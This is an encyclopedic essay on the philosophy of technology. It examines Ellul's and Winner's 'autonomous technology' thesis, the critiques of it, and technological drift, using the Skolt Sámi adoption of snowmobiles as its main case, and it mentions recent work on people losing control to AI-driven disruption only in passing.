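# The autonomous technology thesis: how control can be lost when no one takes it

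## What it means for technology to be out of control

In political theory and the philosophy of technology, "autonomous technology" is a general label for every claim that technology is somehow beyond human control. The American political theorist Langdon Winner defined it this way in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took the phrase from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who had argued in 1954 that "technique" had begun to obey its own laws. Ellul used "technique" to mean all methods rationally arrived at and aimed at efficiency, including office procedure and advertising as well as machines. The autonomous technology thesis, the central claim in this literature, is that technology as a whole, or a large technical system, follows a course that human purposes no longer set. This can happen without any person seizing control or any machine wanting it. A large technical system is a network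 of interdependent equipment, methods, organisations and people, such as a power grid or an army.

The word "autonomous" comes from moral and political thought, and Winner uses it with Immanuel Kant in mind. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when outside laws rule it. Calling technology autonomous then means that no outside law governs it, not even human will, which one would expect to. Ellul concluded that people cannot be autonomous where technique is. Winner describes this as a one-for-one exchange, but it may not be. People could lose control of a system's course without anything else gaining the power to set it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people can lose control through the disruption artificial intelligence (AI) causes, with no AI gaining it. They also complain that much writing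 on the subject never establishes what control is. Winner takes it to mean exercising a dominating influence or holding something in restraint.

Winner admits that the notion is, on the surface, "patently bizarre", but he was interested in how many sober people had arrived at it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, looking back on his work in quantum theory, thought that the spread of technical civilisation had gone far beyond human control, and compared it to a biological process. The biologist René Dubos held that technology cannot in theory escape human control but in practice follows an essentially independent course. Such testimony is weak evidence that technology is out of control, but it does show that the impression is common among scientists. Winner treats this impression as a symptom to be diagnosed.

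### The tool-use view

Saying that something is out of control only matters if somebody expected it to be under control. For technology, that expectation is the tool-use view, the ordinary belief that people first choose their ends and then use neutral means to reach them. Winner finds three assumptions in this view: that people know best the things they have made, that they firmly control these things, and that technology is neutral, so its benefit or harm depends on how people use it.

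Each of these assumptions is sensible. Whoever designs and builds a device knows how its parts fit together and how to take them apart. People also seem to control the tools they design, since they design them for definite purposes. And if a tool is only a means, the person using it deserves the praise or blame.

Winner sees an old picture of mastery behind these assumptions, in which a tool is to its user as a slave is to a master. Aristotle, in the *Politics*, classed slaves as living instruments and said that masters could do without them only if each lifeless instrument did its own work on command, like a shuttle that wove by itself. Francis Bacon extended the picture to nature. He thought the ambition to rule other people was vulgar or at best covetous, but considered the ambition to extend humanity's dominion over the universe wholesome and noble. Winner objects that this way of thinking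 borrows only the despot's idea of power from politics and leaves out participation and consent. One consequence, which Winner does not press, is that anyone who measures control by a master's absolute command will count a good deal of ordinary, partial, shared control as a loss of control.

Still, the three assumptions are hard to defend for modern systems. Most people understand very little of the technology they live by, as they discover when something breaks and they need a specialist, who is just as ignorant outside one field. Someone understands each part, but hardly anyone understands the whole. On control, Winner points to networks that seem to expand by their own momentum, and to the further layers of technology that engineers have had to build to coordinate existing networks. The assumption of neutrality is also doubtful, since the technologies of the industrial age were hardly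 neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society; they favoured some ends and made others close to impossible. Robert McNamara, whom Winner calls the most distinguished of technocrats, found to his frustration that enormous technical systems could not do basic things he wanted from them, such as win a war.

Winner calls such systems "tools without handles". He does not deny that people use technology, and the tool-use view still fits a hand drill or an egg beater. It begins to fail when people are among the tool's working parts. A soldier in an army or a clerk in an insurance company turns up at a set hour and does what the procedure requires. He does not direct the organization to a purpose, so "use" describes very little of what he does. It is harder to say whether a general or a managing director uses the organization, and a good part of the dispute over the thesis is about that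 question.

### Three claims under one label

Winner's label covers at least three different claims, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another.

In the broadest sense, technology is out of control when scientific technology expands and gradually transforms and absorbs human society as a whole. The American historian Henry Adams gave an early version of this idea. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a sixty-four-fold increase. Adams took this for a law of acceleration, as fixed as the laws of mechanics, and concluded that no conscious effort could slow it. The figures alone don't establish that conclusion, because millions of people burning coal for their own reasons might have produced the same growth. Winner notices that people commonly believe both that technological advance is unstoppable and that human beings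 freely choose each step of it, and that they see little contradiction. The two beliefs are compatible if people choose the individual steps without anyone choosing their combined result.

A narrower claim is that particular large systems appear to run and grow by themselves, beyond human intervention. Winner's examples include weapons systems, freeways, and power and communications networks. Winner describes the people in these systems as no longer directing them and mostly obeying their requirements. This claim is easier to test than one about technology as a whole, because one can ask who could have stopped a given road programme and whether they tried. It could also be true of armies but of almost nothing else.

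Individuals must also rely on a complex apparatus that dwarfs them in order to live. Winner thinks that describing modern society as interdependent confuses mutual dependence with dependence that runs mostly one way. A household depends on the electricity company, but the company could cut off that household with almost no effect on itself. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, looking back on Winner's book in 2021, adds that technology constrains people most pervasively by already being there. The public debates whether to accept, regulate or ban each new invention, but takes cars, power plants and antibiotics as given.

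Karl Marx's account of the factory shows why these claims should be kept separate. In *Capital*, Marx described the factory as a lifeless mechanism with the worker as its living appendage, and Winner credits him with what amounts to the first coherent theory of autonomous technology. Yet Marx believed that the capitalist class still controlled the machines. If he was right, individual workers were powerless, but capitalists directed the factory for their own purposes. So the claim about individuals can be true while the autonomous technology thesis is false, and evidence that people feel helpless before a system does not show that no one directs it. Winner gives no single verdict on whether technology is out of control, because he thinks the question has a reasonable answer only for a particular version of the claim.

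### Rebellion, technocracy and accident

Winner reads stories about machines that acquire a will and turn on their makers as symbols. In his view, what looks like life in the machine is human activity that people have put into it and no longer direct. Readers new to the phrase "autonomous technology" are likely to think of such machines, which are common in fiction. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a giant defence computer takes over the American economy and has its designer locked up. The political theorist George Kateb dismissed the fear that machines will develop a volition of their own as one of the stalest emotions in modern life, and Winner grants that this kind of criticism makes a great deal of sense.

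Winner takes a better image for the thesis from Edgar Allan Poe. In 1835 Poe went to see a famous chess-playing automaton and correctly worked out that a man was hidden inside. Winner suggests that if Poe investigated today, he would probably find nobody in the cabinet, because a human being would only get in the way. According to the thesis, no hidden person is controlling the technology, and the machinery has no mind of its own either.

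Ellul's prose invites the misunderstanding because he writes about technique as if it were a person, saying that it "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without". The historian Leo Marx objected to this way of talking in a 2010 essay, which The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* discusses alongside Winner's book. Marx argued that the word "technology" has come to name a phantom object, which hides the relations between people that bring changes about. "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," he wrote. Winner had already answered a similar charge in 1977. He argued that social scientists speak of "society" and "bureaucracy" in the same way and could hardly do otherwise, and that Ellul uses the metaphor deliberately, because people have invested so much of their lives in their methods that the two now move together. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but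 it doesn't settle whether statements that use it are true. To find out, one has to be able to restate them as claims about what particular people and organisations can and cannot do.

Technocracy, or rule by technical experts, is a more serious rival to the thesis because it would explain many of the same facts. Twentieth-century writers expected scientists and engineers to displace politicians, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that people with specialised knowledge had largely taken control of the large corporation in a similar way. These accounts answer the question "Who governs?" Winner instead asks "What governs?", meaning whether conditions, constraints or necessities determine how an advanced technological society operates, whoever holds office. If they do, experts and politicians still make decisions, but the system's requirements shape their roles so closely that their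 choices make little difference. Winner remarks that an elite in that position is comfortable but does not direct the system.

In principle, changing an organisation's leaders can help show whether people or technical demands determine what it does. If a new minister or board with different aims changes its direction, it makes sense to ask who is in control. If successive leaders of quite different character make the same decisions, there is some reason to look for a technical cause. Real cases are seldom so clear, because successors usually come from the same schools and answer to the same shareholders, and a shared interest would produce the same consistency as a technical necessity.

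Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, thought questions like Winner's were a dead end. He wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that a theory that makes them captives of their weapons discourages people from finding out who decides and how. Winner admits that his approach is one-sided and leaves out much that matters in politics, and he warns that ideas of this sort have sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies. He defends it because the usual search for elites misses some significant questions. That seems right as far as it goes, but Melman's worry still supports a practical rule that people should look for whoever controls a technology before concluding that no one does.

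The thesis is mainly about systems in good working order, so a plain accident is a different case. When a boiler bursts, the operators don't get the result they wanted, but they repair it and their purposes don't change. The boundary is not sharp, though, because Winner also counts the unintended consequences of innovation, and complaints that a mechanism does not perform as expected, among reports of autonomous technology. A breakdown can also be instructive even when its cause is trivial. The great blackout on the American East Coast in 1965 was an accident, which is not evidence of whether the power grid had a course of its own, but it showed the people who lived by the grid how little choice they had about keeping it running.

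### A short chronology

Ellul (1912–1994), a historian, sociologist and lay theologian according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, published *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* in 1954. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) recounts that the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended the book to an American research centre. Knopf published John Wilkinson's translation in 1964. It was titled *The Technological Society* because the French word *technique* has no good English equivalent. Ellul returned to the subject in *Le Système technicien* (1977), published in English as *The Technological System* in 1980. Elwell finds more detail in it than new insight.

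Winner's *Autonomous Technology* was also published in 1977. Winner, a political theorist teaching at an institute of technology, took *The Technological Society* as his starting point but thought many of its formulations were flawed.

The constructivist reply came in the 1980s from sociologists who doubted that technology had a logic of its own. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out a programme for studying technological artefacts, like scientific facts, as social constructs. A version of the essay appeared in *The Social Construction of Technological Systems* in 1987.

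In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), the AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any coordinated seizure of power. The paper cites a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe on technological determinism, the family of claims that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. It cites nothing by Ellul or Winner, so any ideas it shares with their work seem to have come from elsewhere.

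## Ellul's concept of technique and its autonomy

Ellul's claims about autonomy depend on what he means by technique. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964) defines it as the methods, in every field of human activity, that are "rationally arrived at" and have "absolute efficiency" for a given stage of development. Aiming at efficiency is therefore not enough. A method counts as technique only until someone finds a more efficient one.

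The phrase "rationally arrived at" in Ellul's definition separates technique from custom. A farmer who ploughs as his father did has a skill, while an agronomist who times three ways of ploughing and recommends the fastest is practising technique. Ellul concedes that courtesy and education were always techniques of a sort, but he thinks it is new for people to calculate such methods, organise them into systems and knowingly apply them as methods.

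Much of technique in this sense needs no machine. Propaganda, which Ellul calls calculated and deliberate, is a clear example. An organiser decides what a crowd should believe and picks the means that work best on it. In planning, experts forecast what is possible and useful before anyone sets targets. Management uses people as its working parts. The ideal administration described in *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980) hires the best staff available, treats each office as a component and runs regularly whatever the staff think. English readers can miss this breadth in the later book because its translator renders the French *technique* as "technology".

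Elwell's chapter *The Sociology of Technique* defines technique more narrowly, as the rational method organisations use to reach their goals as efficiently as current technology and social organisation allow. This definition is easier to apply because organisations usually state some goals, but it leaves out private matters such as sex, friendship and play, which Ellul wanted to include.

### The six characteristics

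*The Technological Society* lists six characteristics of modern technique: automatism, self-augmentation, monism, the necessary linking together of techniques, universalism and autonomy. The later book covers much of the same material with newer examples.

Ellul's idea of automatism is that when two methods compete for the same job, their measured results decide which is used, and the person who appears to choose merely registers those results. He extends the idea to what happens afterward, when older methods disappear and people and institutions adjust to the new one. Port authorities, for example, rebuilt their docks around container ships.

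Ellul uses "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows as if by an inner force, because people do all the work but none of them decides the result. On his account, most progress comes from thousands of small improvements that any diligent worker can make within a specialty, and each improvement gives other people something to build on. He thinks that a hundred people studying a problem together get further than one person who works on it a hundred times as long. Technique also grows because it creates problems that require more technique. Better packaging produces more refuse, so towns need incinerators, and old cars need plants to crush them. Organisations add to the growth too. Once a country has a roads administration with staff and equipment, it keeps building roads after the network is adequate.

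Ellul supports this with cases of simultaneous invention. Several countries claim to have invented the telephone, the cinema and the radio, and he infers that people with the same equipment and the same problems will arrive at the same devices. This is decent evidence that no particular inventor was necessary, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have steered the outcome, since a government can refuse to fund a device that a dozen laboratories are ready to build.

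Monism is the claim that all techniques form one whole with the same traits everywhere. Ellul sees common characteristics in a rocket and a television set, and in how an office is organised and how an aeroplane is built. He concludes that people cannot put a technique to whatever use they like, because it brings certain demands and social changes whatever its owners intend. Monism is the least well supported of the six claims. An office and an aircraft factory may both divide work into measured steps, but this resemblance does not show that they depend on each other.

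The linking of techniques is more concrete, because one can say exactly what depended on what. Textile machines and steam engines could not run smoothly without precisely made metal parts. The historian Maurice Daumas held that James Watt's condensing engine needed John Wilkinson's boring machine, which made the piston fit tightly in the cylinder. Ellul doubts that the machine was necessary, since a good craftsman might have done the job as well, but he points out that the craftsman would have had to learn a new technique.

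Universalism means that technique spreads to every country and into every kind of activity. Ellul holds that it has the same causes and effects in England, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union, and he treats the differences as secondary. He grants that local cultures survive, but counts them as folklore that doesn't interfere with technique. A critic might reply that Ellul finds technique to be the same everywhere because he sets the differences aside in advance.

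### Autonomy from economy, politics and morality

Autonomy, the last of the six, means that existing techniques determine the direction of technique, and that the economy, the state and morality no longer do.

The economic part of Ellul's argument is the hardest to defend. He concedes that invention increasingly requires capital, and that a shortage of money can stop people from applying what they have invented. He maintains only that the economy can help or obstruct technique but never determines its direction. He compares technique to a sovereign state, which is limited by other states but is still in a quite different position from a colony. This is a fair answer to readers who thought that autonomy had to be absolute or nothing, but the line between obstructing and steering is not obvious. Ellul himself reports that financiers often pay for small improvements to known medicines rather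 than research on original ones, which he regards as outside interference. Yet if investors regularly decide which of several possible lines of research get money, they are setting part of the direction.

Governments make decisions about technology, and Ellul doesn't deny it. But he argues that specialists prepare those decisions, that states favour techniques that increase their power, and that politicians who override technical considerations usually do badly. He returns to the example of French nuclear power. In 1952 France chose reactors that ran on natural uranium, partly to be independent of the United States, but in 1969 the government gave up and switched to American-style reactors that used enriched uranium. He also describes how Peru asked the Soviet Union in 1968 about mining the copper at Cuajone, and the Soviet experts reported that only the Americans had the technology to do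 it properly. In that case, technical capacity mattered more than ideology. But Ellul also mentions that a country in Peru's position could leave its riches in the ground, which would be a political decision.

Ellul thinks most educated people are inconsistent about the morality of research. They agree that a researcher must be free to investigate anything, but ask the technician to apply the results only for good. Ellul argues that research and application are the same conduct, so exempting research from moral judgment exempts its application too. In time, he says, people come to draw their morality from technique, and admire precision, seriousness and hard work because technical systems need them. Some of his evidence for this is slight. In a 1961 survey, French science students agreed almost unanimously that philosophy had no value, but this mostly shows what they thought of a compulsory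 subject. The same book also mentions some contrary evidence, since the biologists around Paul Berg called in 1974 for a halt to some research in their own field.

### A tendency or a fate

Readers could easily take this for fatalism, especially since Ellul opens the final chapter of *The Technological Society* by calling it "vanity" to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world now coming into being. He limits the claim in several ways in the later book.

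Ellul rejects living, thinking machines as a fantasy. He insists that comparing a modern factory with a single control room to a body with a brain is only a simile, and that the factory cannot run without trained and attentive people. He also dismisses the image of a contest between a robot computer and a human being who has lost his brain. He accepts that no technology develops outside an economic, political and intellectual context. The setting may favour or hinder an innovation, and people must already be willing to ask whether a method is efficient rather than whether it conforms to something sacred. He does not think that society has become a machine, and describes it as full of short circuits and chaos, with large areas that technique has not reached.

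Ellul answers the charge of fatalism by saying that he is describing what people do collectively. Each person can still make and direct choices, but only among the options that existing techniques make available, and together these choices produce further technical growth. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, illustrate this with the personal computer industry. It did not have to grow up around San Jose, but that accident happened within a larger tendency. On this reading, a single exception does not refute Ellul, any more than one tall family refutes a statistic about average height.

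He also says explicitly that the movement of technique is not absolutely irremediable, so he is not a strict fatalist. He thinks people could redirect it with tremendous effort, but would first have to give up the comfortable belief that technology is neutral. A milder criticism is that he rules out most of the ways that effort might succeed. He expects a state strong enough to master technology to be far more oppressive than the present one. He thinks that citizens cannot study every technical question, and that those who do study one find the experts contradicting each other. He leaves his own solutions to a later work.

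### Technique as a system

By 1977 Ellul thought the phrase "technological society" no longer went far enough, because techniques had joined into a system, a set of interdependent parts that follow a common regularity. He takes an illustration from a study by Georges Seurat. In the old factory, families of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so trouble in one did not spread to the others. In the newer factory, one large machine performs each stage, material flows continuously, and information from every stage goes to one control room. Without stocks between the stages, no part can fail or change without affecting the others. Ellul sees techniques across society becoming connected in a similar way, with computers handling the flow of information.

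Ellul argues that this system lacks feedback, which he defines strictly as a correction at the source of a process. If a room is too hot, a thermostat that turns down the boiler provides feedback, while a person who opens a window only compensates. In his main example, French builders put up the housing that was cheapest by technical standards for twenty years, although its social and psychological results were disastrous. The harm appeared in people's lives, which building engineers do not measure, so someone would have had to bring that information back to the start of the process and change the design. Ellul allows that human beings could do this, but he thinks that people formed by technique will mostly compensate instead, for example by creating a new social service.

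Hanks and Hanks raise the American environmental movement as a counterexample, from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Clean Air Act. They answer on Ellul's behalf that he never denied that movements could improve particular things. They also count smokestack scrubbers and emissions trading as technical solutions to acid rain, a problem that technology had caused. A scrubber fits that description because it cleans the gas after the furnace has produced it. Emissions trading fits less well, because a company that has to pay for its sulphur emissions may switch to a cleaner fuel, which corrects the problem at its source. Ellul could reply that by "source" he means the growth of technique as a whole, but then no one could check the claim that feedback is absent by looking at power stations or housing estates.

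The later book also argues that technique advances causally and without a goal, "pushed from behind" in Ellul's phrase. He considers the ends people usually propose, including happiness, national greatness, scientific knowledge and profit, and finds each either too vague to direct anything or added afterwards as a justification. He argues that technicians instead pursue the next thing that is not quite possible yet. His example is NASA's planning after the American government cut back the agency's work in 1970. A report on what should follow the Apollo programme left every question open except whether to continue.

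Engineers have goals, so the claim makes sense only when applied to the combined result of their work. Ellul overreaches when he adds that no innovation is in man's true interest, since he grants elsewhere in the same book that technology has eased suffering and lengthened lives.

### The automatism argument

Ellul's case for automatism is the nearest he comes to a formal argument, although he never sets it out in steps. It seems to run as follows:

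1. People choose between methods by comparing their efficiency.
2. In any such comparison, one method is the most efficient.
3. Nobody can justify refusing the most efficient method.
4. Therefore the person who chooses only records a result.

Ellul compares the choice to arithmetic. Four is bigger than three, and nobody can decide otherwise. He concludes that a machine could make the choice just as well.

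The first premise is too strong as a description of behaviour, since companies launch many inefficient products. Hanks and Hanks suggest a weaker reading, in which people in a technological society justify their methods as efficient, whether or not they are. This is more plausible and still supports much of Ellul's argument, because it makes efficiency the reason that counts when people argue about what to do.

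The serious problem is in the second premise. Suppose that one way of farming a hectare yields 10 tonnes with five workers, and another yields 6 tonnes with one worker. The first method produces more per hectare (10 tonnes against 6), but the second produces more per worker (6 tonnes against 2). Both calculations are correct, and more data would not decide between them. Efficiency is a ratio of output to some input, so "the most efficient method" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses the input. A country with little land and many people who need work has reason to choose land, while a country with empty plains and few farmhands has reason to choose labour.

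Ellul anticipated something like this objection. When people give up a method that is excellent by one standard, he says, they have analysed the results more deeply and found it less efficient in other respects. He mentions managers who accept lower output per head because it is steadier. But a deeper analysis of the two farms only produces a longer list of results, and somebody must still decide how much weight to give each one.

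A defender of Ellul might answer that prices supply the weights. Let a hectare cost *r* in rent and a worker cost *w* in wages, and ignore other costs. A tonne then costs (*r* + 5*w*)/10 by the first method and (*r* + *w*)/6 by the second. The first is cheaper when the rent of a hectare exceeds the wages of five workers (*r* > 5*w*). So a farmer who knows the local rent and wages does seem to read off the answer, much as Ellul says. But rents and wages depend on who owns the land, how many people are looking for work and what the law allows, so the economy and politics determine the choice of technique. Ellul can keep automatism this way only by giving up much of the autonomy from both that he also claimed for technique.

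Ellul's own example of the reactors has the same structure. He says that enriched uranium proved to be the only usable formula for producing electricity, but also that France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for a bomb. As a source of plutonium outside American control, the French reactors were not obviously a mistake. The "technical" verdict of 1969 came after the government had changed the reactors' main purpose.

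The second premise holds in some cases. If a third method yielded 10 tonnes with one worker, it would beat the first on labour and the second on land without doing worse on either, so choosing between those two measures would not change the result. When one method is at least as good on everything people care about and better on something, choosing it is close to automatic. Some medical advances may be like this. Ellul mistakenly treats such cases as typical. He says, for instance, that when highway builders must choose between roadside trees and the speed of cars, speed wins without deliberation. Speed may always have won in France in 1969, but trees and speed are different goods, so in each case someone had put speed first.

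Ellul defends the third premise by asking what reason anyone could give for doing without an available technique. People can give reasons, such as beauty, safety or religious duty. His point is that technicians give these reasons no weight. That may well be true of many technicians, but it doesn't show that the reasons are bad. He also points out that an engineer who uses century-old methods won't find a job. Such competition can make it ruinous to refuse a technique, but the refusal could still be justified.

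### Breadth, mechanism and refutation

Critics can also object that the definition is too broad. Ellul reviews the labels that other writers had given modern society, including "industrial society" and "consumer society", and finds technique behind every one. For example, consumption depends on advertising, which is a technique. With a term this broad, he could hardly have failed to find it. In *The Technological Society*, he also counts amusement among the human techniques but describes it as spontaneous and nondeliberate, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "rationally arrived at" in his own definition.

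Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), defends the breadth of Ellul's term by pointing to ordinary English. By the twentieth century people were already using "technology" for tools, machines, organisations, methods and systems, and for all of these together, so Ellul's term is not much broader than common usage. This is a good defence of the word, but it helps less with causal claims, because a person who says that technique changes politics has to identify the technique separately from the politics. If electoral campaigning is itself a technique, the supposed cause already includes part of the effect.

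Another complaint is that Ellul describes a tendency without giving a mechanism. He often writes that "everything takes place as if" technique had a force of its own, but this doesn't explain what produces the appearance. His best reply is a comparison with markets. A market results from many separate offers and demands without anyone setting out to create it, and once it exists it has regularities that no buyer or seller chose. Ellul's account of self-augmentation contains some parts of a similar explanation, namely the small improvements, the problems that call for further techniques, and the road builders who keep building. But he connects these parts only loosely. An economist can say what will usually happen to a price when demand rises, while Ellul offers nothing as definite about when technical growth will speed up, slow down or change direction.

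In *In and Out of Control*, the philosopher David Roden tries to give Ellul's theory a sounder basis. He values Ellul's account because it is naturalistic. Martin Heidegger also denied that technology is a neutral instrument, but he explained this by how people relate to Being, whereas Ellul explained it by conditions in actual societies. Roden divides Ellul's theory into an account of what technique essentially is, namely efficiency, and an account of the conditions under which it becomes autonomous. He argues that the two conflict because techniques can become autonomous only if people can replicate them in many different contexts, and a technique that moves freely between contexts has no fixed essence. To explain replication, he uses Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability, the capacity of a sign to function again in settings its author never had in mind.

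Bookkeeping illustrates this, though the example is not Roden's. A monastery, a shipping company and a charity can all copy the same way of keeping accounts, and it may spread and improve through all of them without any of them controlling it. They need not share a purpose, or even agree on what the accounts are for. Roden therefore drops Ellul's claim that efficiency is the essence of technique. He holds that technical processes may well be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, much as Ellul thought, but that there are no grounds for saying they prescribe particular values. This fits the farming example, where the arithmetic did not determine whether to value land or labour. It also removes much of what alarmed Ellul, who believed that technique was replacing every other value with its own.

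The hardest objection to answer is that nothing could refute Ellul's theory, because he counts opposite outcomes as confirmation, which means that neither outcome is evidence for it. American research spending rose from 2.4 per cent of the federal budget in 1948 to 12.6 per cent in 1965, and Ellul counts such growth as self-augmentation. When spending began to fall soon afterwards, he replied that technical growth would resume in another field. He treats personal freedom in the same way. He takes conformity among engineers as a sign of the system's power, but he also takes engineers with long hair and bell-bottoms as a sign of its flexibility, since they still do their engineering.

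Some of Ellul's narrower claims can be tested against evidence. He held that large numbers of very small businesses were unfavourable to technical growth and that only large firms could meet its conditions. The small companies that started the personal computer industry count against that. He also predicted that when a government defies a technical imperative, the decision will eventually ruin the government. Researchers could check this by looking at what happened to governments that overrode their engineers, but they would first have to define what counts as ruin.

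## Technological drift

Like Ellul, Winner sees technical change as the sum of many small steps, but he is less sure that the sum has a character of its own. In his account, people apply many technologies for narrow reasons, and the technologies then interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. He calls the accumulated change, which nobody chose as a whole, technological drift.

He proposes the word as a replacement for "determinism", which suggests a law-bound process with an inevitable conclusion. He sees instead a number of innovations moving in different directions towards very uncertain destinations. He borrows from the economist Robert Heilbroner, who treated technological determinism as the problem of one historical period, in which people have released the forces of technical change but have only rudimentary means of guiding them. If Heilbroner is right, the condition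 could end once people develop better means, which would not be true of a law of history.

Drift still resembles determinism in that most people live with results they did not choose. Winner gives the example of a badly built supertanker that breaks up and spreads oil over the beaches. He disputes the idea that society chose to run this risk, since nobody remembers being consulted about the design of the ship, the form of Aristotle Onassis's company or the political conditions under which the ships sail.

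This answer conflates two complaints, one about private power and one about drift. Onassis did decide to build a fleet of supertankers, and Winner grants that a few people make choices that bind the many. If that were all, the spill would be an ordinary case of private power, and the remedy would be to make shipowners accountable. The further claim about drift is that decades of partial decisions by shipowners, designers, governments and customers produced a situation that none of them, including Onassis, decided on.

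### From narrow choices to lasting results

Winner's account of drift implies four steps, though he does not list them himself. First, people adopt a technology because it does a particular job better. Their choices then interact with each other and with the way people already live. People notice the wider effects only after those effects have spread. By then so much depends on the technology that going back is very difficult, as in lock-in, where past adoption makes switching too costly for any single adopter.

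All four are needed. When a new stove fills the kitchen with smoke, its owner notices that evening and does something about it. When an effect appears late but is easy to undo, people lose little more than some time. The serious cases are those in which people discover the effect only after it has become impractical to reverse.

### Snowmobiles among the Skolt Sámi

Winner's fullest example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people of the far north of Finland. Finland had already lost their home territory to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and the people of one old village, Suenjel, had moved to the area around Sevettijärvi (Itkonen 2018, *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*). Pelto did fieldwork there in 1958–59, before anyone had a snowmobile, and again in 1967.

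The dates and numbers are clearest for the neighbouring district of Kaldoaivi, where herders were the first in Finland to mechanise. Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971), in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, report that dealers brought the snowmobile to northern Finland at the end of 1961. Late in 1962 four Kaldoaivi herders bought machines. They were young, active and wealthy, and they held influential positions in the local herding association. By 1964 snowmobiles were in general use for herding, and within four years of their arrival herders had completely given up the reindeer sled. The last man in the parish to travel by sled, in the winter of 1966–67, was seventy years old, and he finally bought a snowmobile too. (Winner writes that the machines replaced dogsleds, but these herders used reindeer to pull their sleds and dogs to help drive the herd.)

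The herders chose snowmobiles for their speed. Before that, men on skis and sleds stayed out with their animals for weeks at a time and could arrange only one or two main roundups a season. In the 1968–69 season, Kaldoaivi herders with about 40 snowmobiles gathered 5,110 reindeer in six main roundups and sold 1,750 of them.

The snowmobile also had effects that nobody had intended. In Sevettijärvi, according to Winner, the herdsmen gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to their animals. The reindeer, which had been fairly tame, went wild, and only an organised group of herders on snowmobiles could corral them. This probably made the change hard to reverse. A herder who regretted switching to a snowmobile could not simply go back to skis, because the old method had relied on animals that were used to people. In Kaldoaivi the herders had also sold their draught reindeer to other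 parts of Lapland, mostly for racing.

A snowmobile cost between $1,000 and $1,400 in 1969, a heavy expense for most families. Müller-Wille and Pelto found that early buyers gained an advantage that forced the remaining herders to buy a machine or leave herding, and that the economic gains went to the fairly small group who could afford one. In Sevettijärvi, many families sold animals to meet the costs and eventually left herding. Men who were expert in the old methods became unemployed, a condition unknown in the traditional culture, or swallowed their pride and worked for wages. The successful herders acquired washing machines, telephones and chain saws, which people soon considered necessities. Within a few years, a highly egalitarian society had become hierarchical.

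Winner comments that from one point of view the Skolts "knew exactly what they were doing", and from another "they never knew what hit them". The Kaldoaivi record suggests a more exact description, because the herders did not all face the same choice. The four men who bought in 1962 could have carried on as before and lost nothing. A herder deciding two or three years later had to weigh the price of a machine against the prospect of giving up his living. Each purchase was voluntary in that nobody ordered it, but it left the remaining herders with a worse alternative to buying.

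It is less certain how much of this the snowmobile caused. Winner reports that the Sevettijärvi herds shrank sharply and suggests that the chases may have strained pregnant females. The weather may also have contributed, since Müller-Wille and Pelto record that several hundred reindeer starved in Kaldoaivi in the spring of 1968 after an extreme winter.

The later history has the same difficulty. Itkonen found that all the Skolts of Sevettijärvi used reindeer for their livelihood in 1951, but only a quarter of them herded by 2002. Of the 41 herding households that remained, two owned more than 400 reindeer each, while 18 owned fewer than 80. He names two main causes, mechanisation and a state policy introduced after Finland joined the European Union in 1995, which subsidised only owners with at least 80 reindeer. Officials wanted to concentrate ownership, so the policy's part in the change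 was deliberate and does not count as drift.

Snowmobiles also had milder effects elsewhere. Stammler, in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra* (2009), argues that they did not have the same revolutionary impact on the Russian tundra, and Nakada (2021), in *Reindeer Sleds and Snowmobiles*, makes a similar point from four cases among herders in the Republic of Sakha, in Siberia. Ownership may be part of the explanation. Itkonen notes that state organisations owned most of the reindeer on Russia's Kola Peninsula when herding was mechanised, so few families there could have lost a large private herd to the cost of a machine. These comparisons count against any simple determinism in which the same machine always produces the same society. They are compatible with drift, in which the result depends on the conditions into which the machine is introduced. Pelto thought that neither "techno-economic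 determinism" nor "cultural causation" could account for what he had seen.

Some of the side effects were good, and herders reversed at least one of the changes. Kitti's *Reindeer herding of the Finnish Sámi* credits the snowmobile with the disappearance of hydatid disease, a parasitic infection that passes between dogs and reindeer and sometimes infects people, because herders with snowmobiles kept far fewer dogs. In Utsjoki, the parish that includes Kaldoaivi, herders stopped using dogs for the last stage of the roundup, found within a few seasons that this was a problem, and corrected it simply by using dogs again.

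### Interest groups that form too late

Drift is awkward for pluralism, a theory of democracy that was standard in American political science when Winner was writing. Pluralists such as David Truman and Robert Dahl, who built on James Madison, held that people notice what affects their well-being, form groups to defend it and bargain with other groups over scarce resources. In their view, no central authority has to know what is good for everyone, because each group looks after its own members.

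The theory assumes that people know they have an interest while there is still something to bargain over, but under drift they often don't. In the winter of 1962 a poor herding family had no obvious reason to object when four men in the next district bought snowmobiles, and there was no group it could join to represent those who would later lose out. Winner cites pollution and the loss of privacy to information technology as cases in which people discovered their interest only after the damage was done. A group that forms at that stage can ask for compensation or a share of the benefits, but it can't take part in the original decision. Winner calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", after the saying about closing the barn door once the horses have gone.

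He makes lateness sound more final than it usually is. A group that forms after a river is polluted is too late to save that year's fish, but it can still get the factory to stop. Late action is useless only when the effect is also irreversible. Objecting early doesn't guarantee success either. Shortly after the Finnish state introduced its subsidy policy, 85 per cent of the Sevettijärvi herders objected to it, according to Itkonen, but the state went on concentrating ownership. The herders understood their interest, but they were few and far from the officials who made the decision.

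### Consequences that are "not not intended"

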